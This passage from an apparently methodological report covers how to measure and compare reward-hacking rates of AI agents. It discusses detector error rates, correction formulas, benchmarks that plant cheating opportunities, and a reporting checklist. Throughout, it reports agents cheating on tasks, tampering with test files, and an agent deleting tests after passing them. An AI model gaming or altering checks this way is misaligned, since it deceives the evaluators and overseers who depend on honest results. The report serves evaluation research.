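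A small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate substantially. If the true specificity were 96% instead of 95%, the 5.9% reading would correspond to a true rate of 2.2%. If it were 94%, the formula would give a slightly negative rate, which in practice means the rate is indistinguishable from zero. Estimating a specificity near 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 clean runs, far more than most groups check by hand.

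The formula can also give a negative rate when someone has already removed the detector's errors from the count. Gabor and colleagues report that METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs, or 2.3%, with a detector that flagged 4.6% of clean runs and missed 16.7% of hacks. That detector should flag about 4.6% of runs even if none were hacks, so the formula gives −2.9%. The 2.3% presumably counts only the hacks that remained after people reviewed the flags, so correcting it again for false alarms would be a mistake.

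Published error rates don't always use the same definitions. Thaman audited 50 flagged runs, found that 3 were flagged wrongly, and called this a 6% false-positive rate. That is the share of flagged runs that were clean, but the correction formula uses the share of clean runs that get flagged. If the software flags 5% of all runs, 3 wrong flags in 50 imply that it flags only about 0.3% of clean runs. Entering 94% as the specificity would turn a measured hacking rate of 5% into a negative corrected rate. Thaman also found no hacks among 50 unflagged runs, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still be hacks.

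Gabor and colleagues compared three detectors on the same submissions, and people reviewed the ones that were flagged. The first detector looked for programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. It flagged 14, of which 7 were hacks, 3 were heuristic solutions and 4 were honest mistakes, and it missed hacks that failed even the visible tests. The second checked for changes to the test files. It found one real hack, but it also flagged five cases in which Google's Gemini CLI had deleted the tests after passing them. The third used language models as judges, and the best of these made very few errors on problems with sound tests.

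GPT-5, the judge for the later experiments, missed 2 of the 12 hacks. That is a sensitivity of 83%, but with so few hacks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 95%. The reviewers also looked mainly at submissions that some detector had flagged, so a hack that fooled every detector usually wouldn't count as a miss.

Benchmark designers can avoid most false alarms by planting the opportunity to cheat. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), a run counts as a hack only if the agent accesses material placed in the environment for that purpose. Every flagged run did access that material, but agents can also cheat in ways the check doesn't cover, so the rates are lower bounds. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses the gap between public and hidden scores to tell whether an improvement is real.

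Detectors still make many errors on long runs. In October 2026, Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta introduced HackBench in *Aligning Autoresearch*. The benchmark tests whether models can find the exact commands with which a research agent hacked its task. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (Yang, 2026) reports that it contains 169 runs, 41 with naturally occurring hacks and 128 with hacks that the researchers inserted. The runs average 264 commands, and typically only one is part of the hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 score of 64.9 out of 100, the next best had 61.5, and all the others were below 53 (Yang, 2026). F1 combines the share of hacking commands found with the share of flagged commands that were hacks. If the two shares were equal, the best model would miss about a third of the hacking commands, and about a third of its flags would be wrong.

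Finding the right command is harder than deciding whether a run contains a hack, so an F1 of 65 can't be used as the sensitivity in the correction formula. But transcript length affects both tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues noticed that their judge missed cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and their transcripts averaged about 111, so they added pattern-matching software and human review.

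### Making rates comparable

The easiest way to find out why two groups disagree is to audit one set of transcripts by both groups' standards. Applying CAISI's standard to the 506 baseline runs from 2026 would show how much of the remaining sixfold gap comes from the audit, without any new agent runs. This requires access to the transcripts. Those from *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* are public, and CAISI encourages evaluators to share their review methods when they report results. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which prevents outsiders from rerunning the tests.

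Rates per success need particular care because they depend on an agent's ability as well as its behaviour. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and passes 5 by cheating and 5 honestly. If a more capable version still passes 5 by cheating but passes 45 honestly, its rate per success falls from 50% to 10%, while its rate per attempt stays at 5%.

Small samples limit most comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 cheated on 5 of 23 baseline tasks, or 21.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 10% to 42%. Thaman gave each model 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model with zero exploits in all 75 runs could still have a true rate of almost 4%. Pooling runs across models adds less information than the same number of independent runs would, because the models all face the same tasks and often find the same loopholes. Resampling whole tasks therefore gives a more accurate confidence interval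 than treating every run as independent.

A difference between two exploit rates reflects the models only if both groups used the same tasks and the same scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Readers can check this, and compare the rates, if both studies report:

- the tasks, tools, time limits and full prompt, including any rule against cheating;
- the definition of a hack, and whether it covers failed attempts and behaviour that breaks no stated rule;
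- the number of attempts, successes, hacked attempts and hacked successes for each model, so that readers can calculate rates per attempt and per success;
- the detector's sensitivity and specificity, the number of runs used to measure them, and whether people reviewed the flags before the final count;
- confidence intervals that allow for repeated use of the same tasks;
- the transcripts, with the auditors' label for each run.
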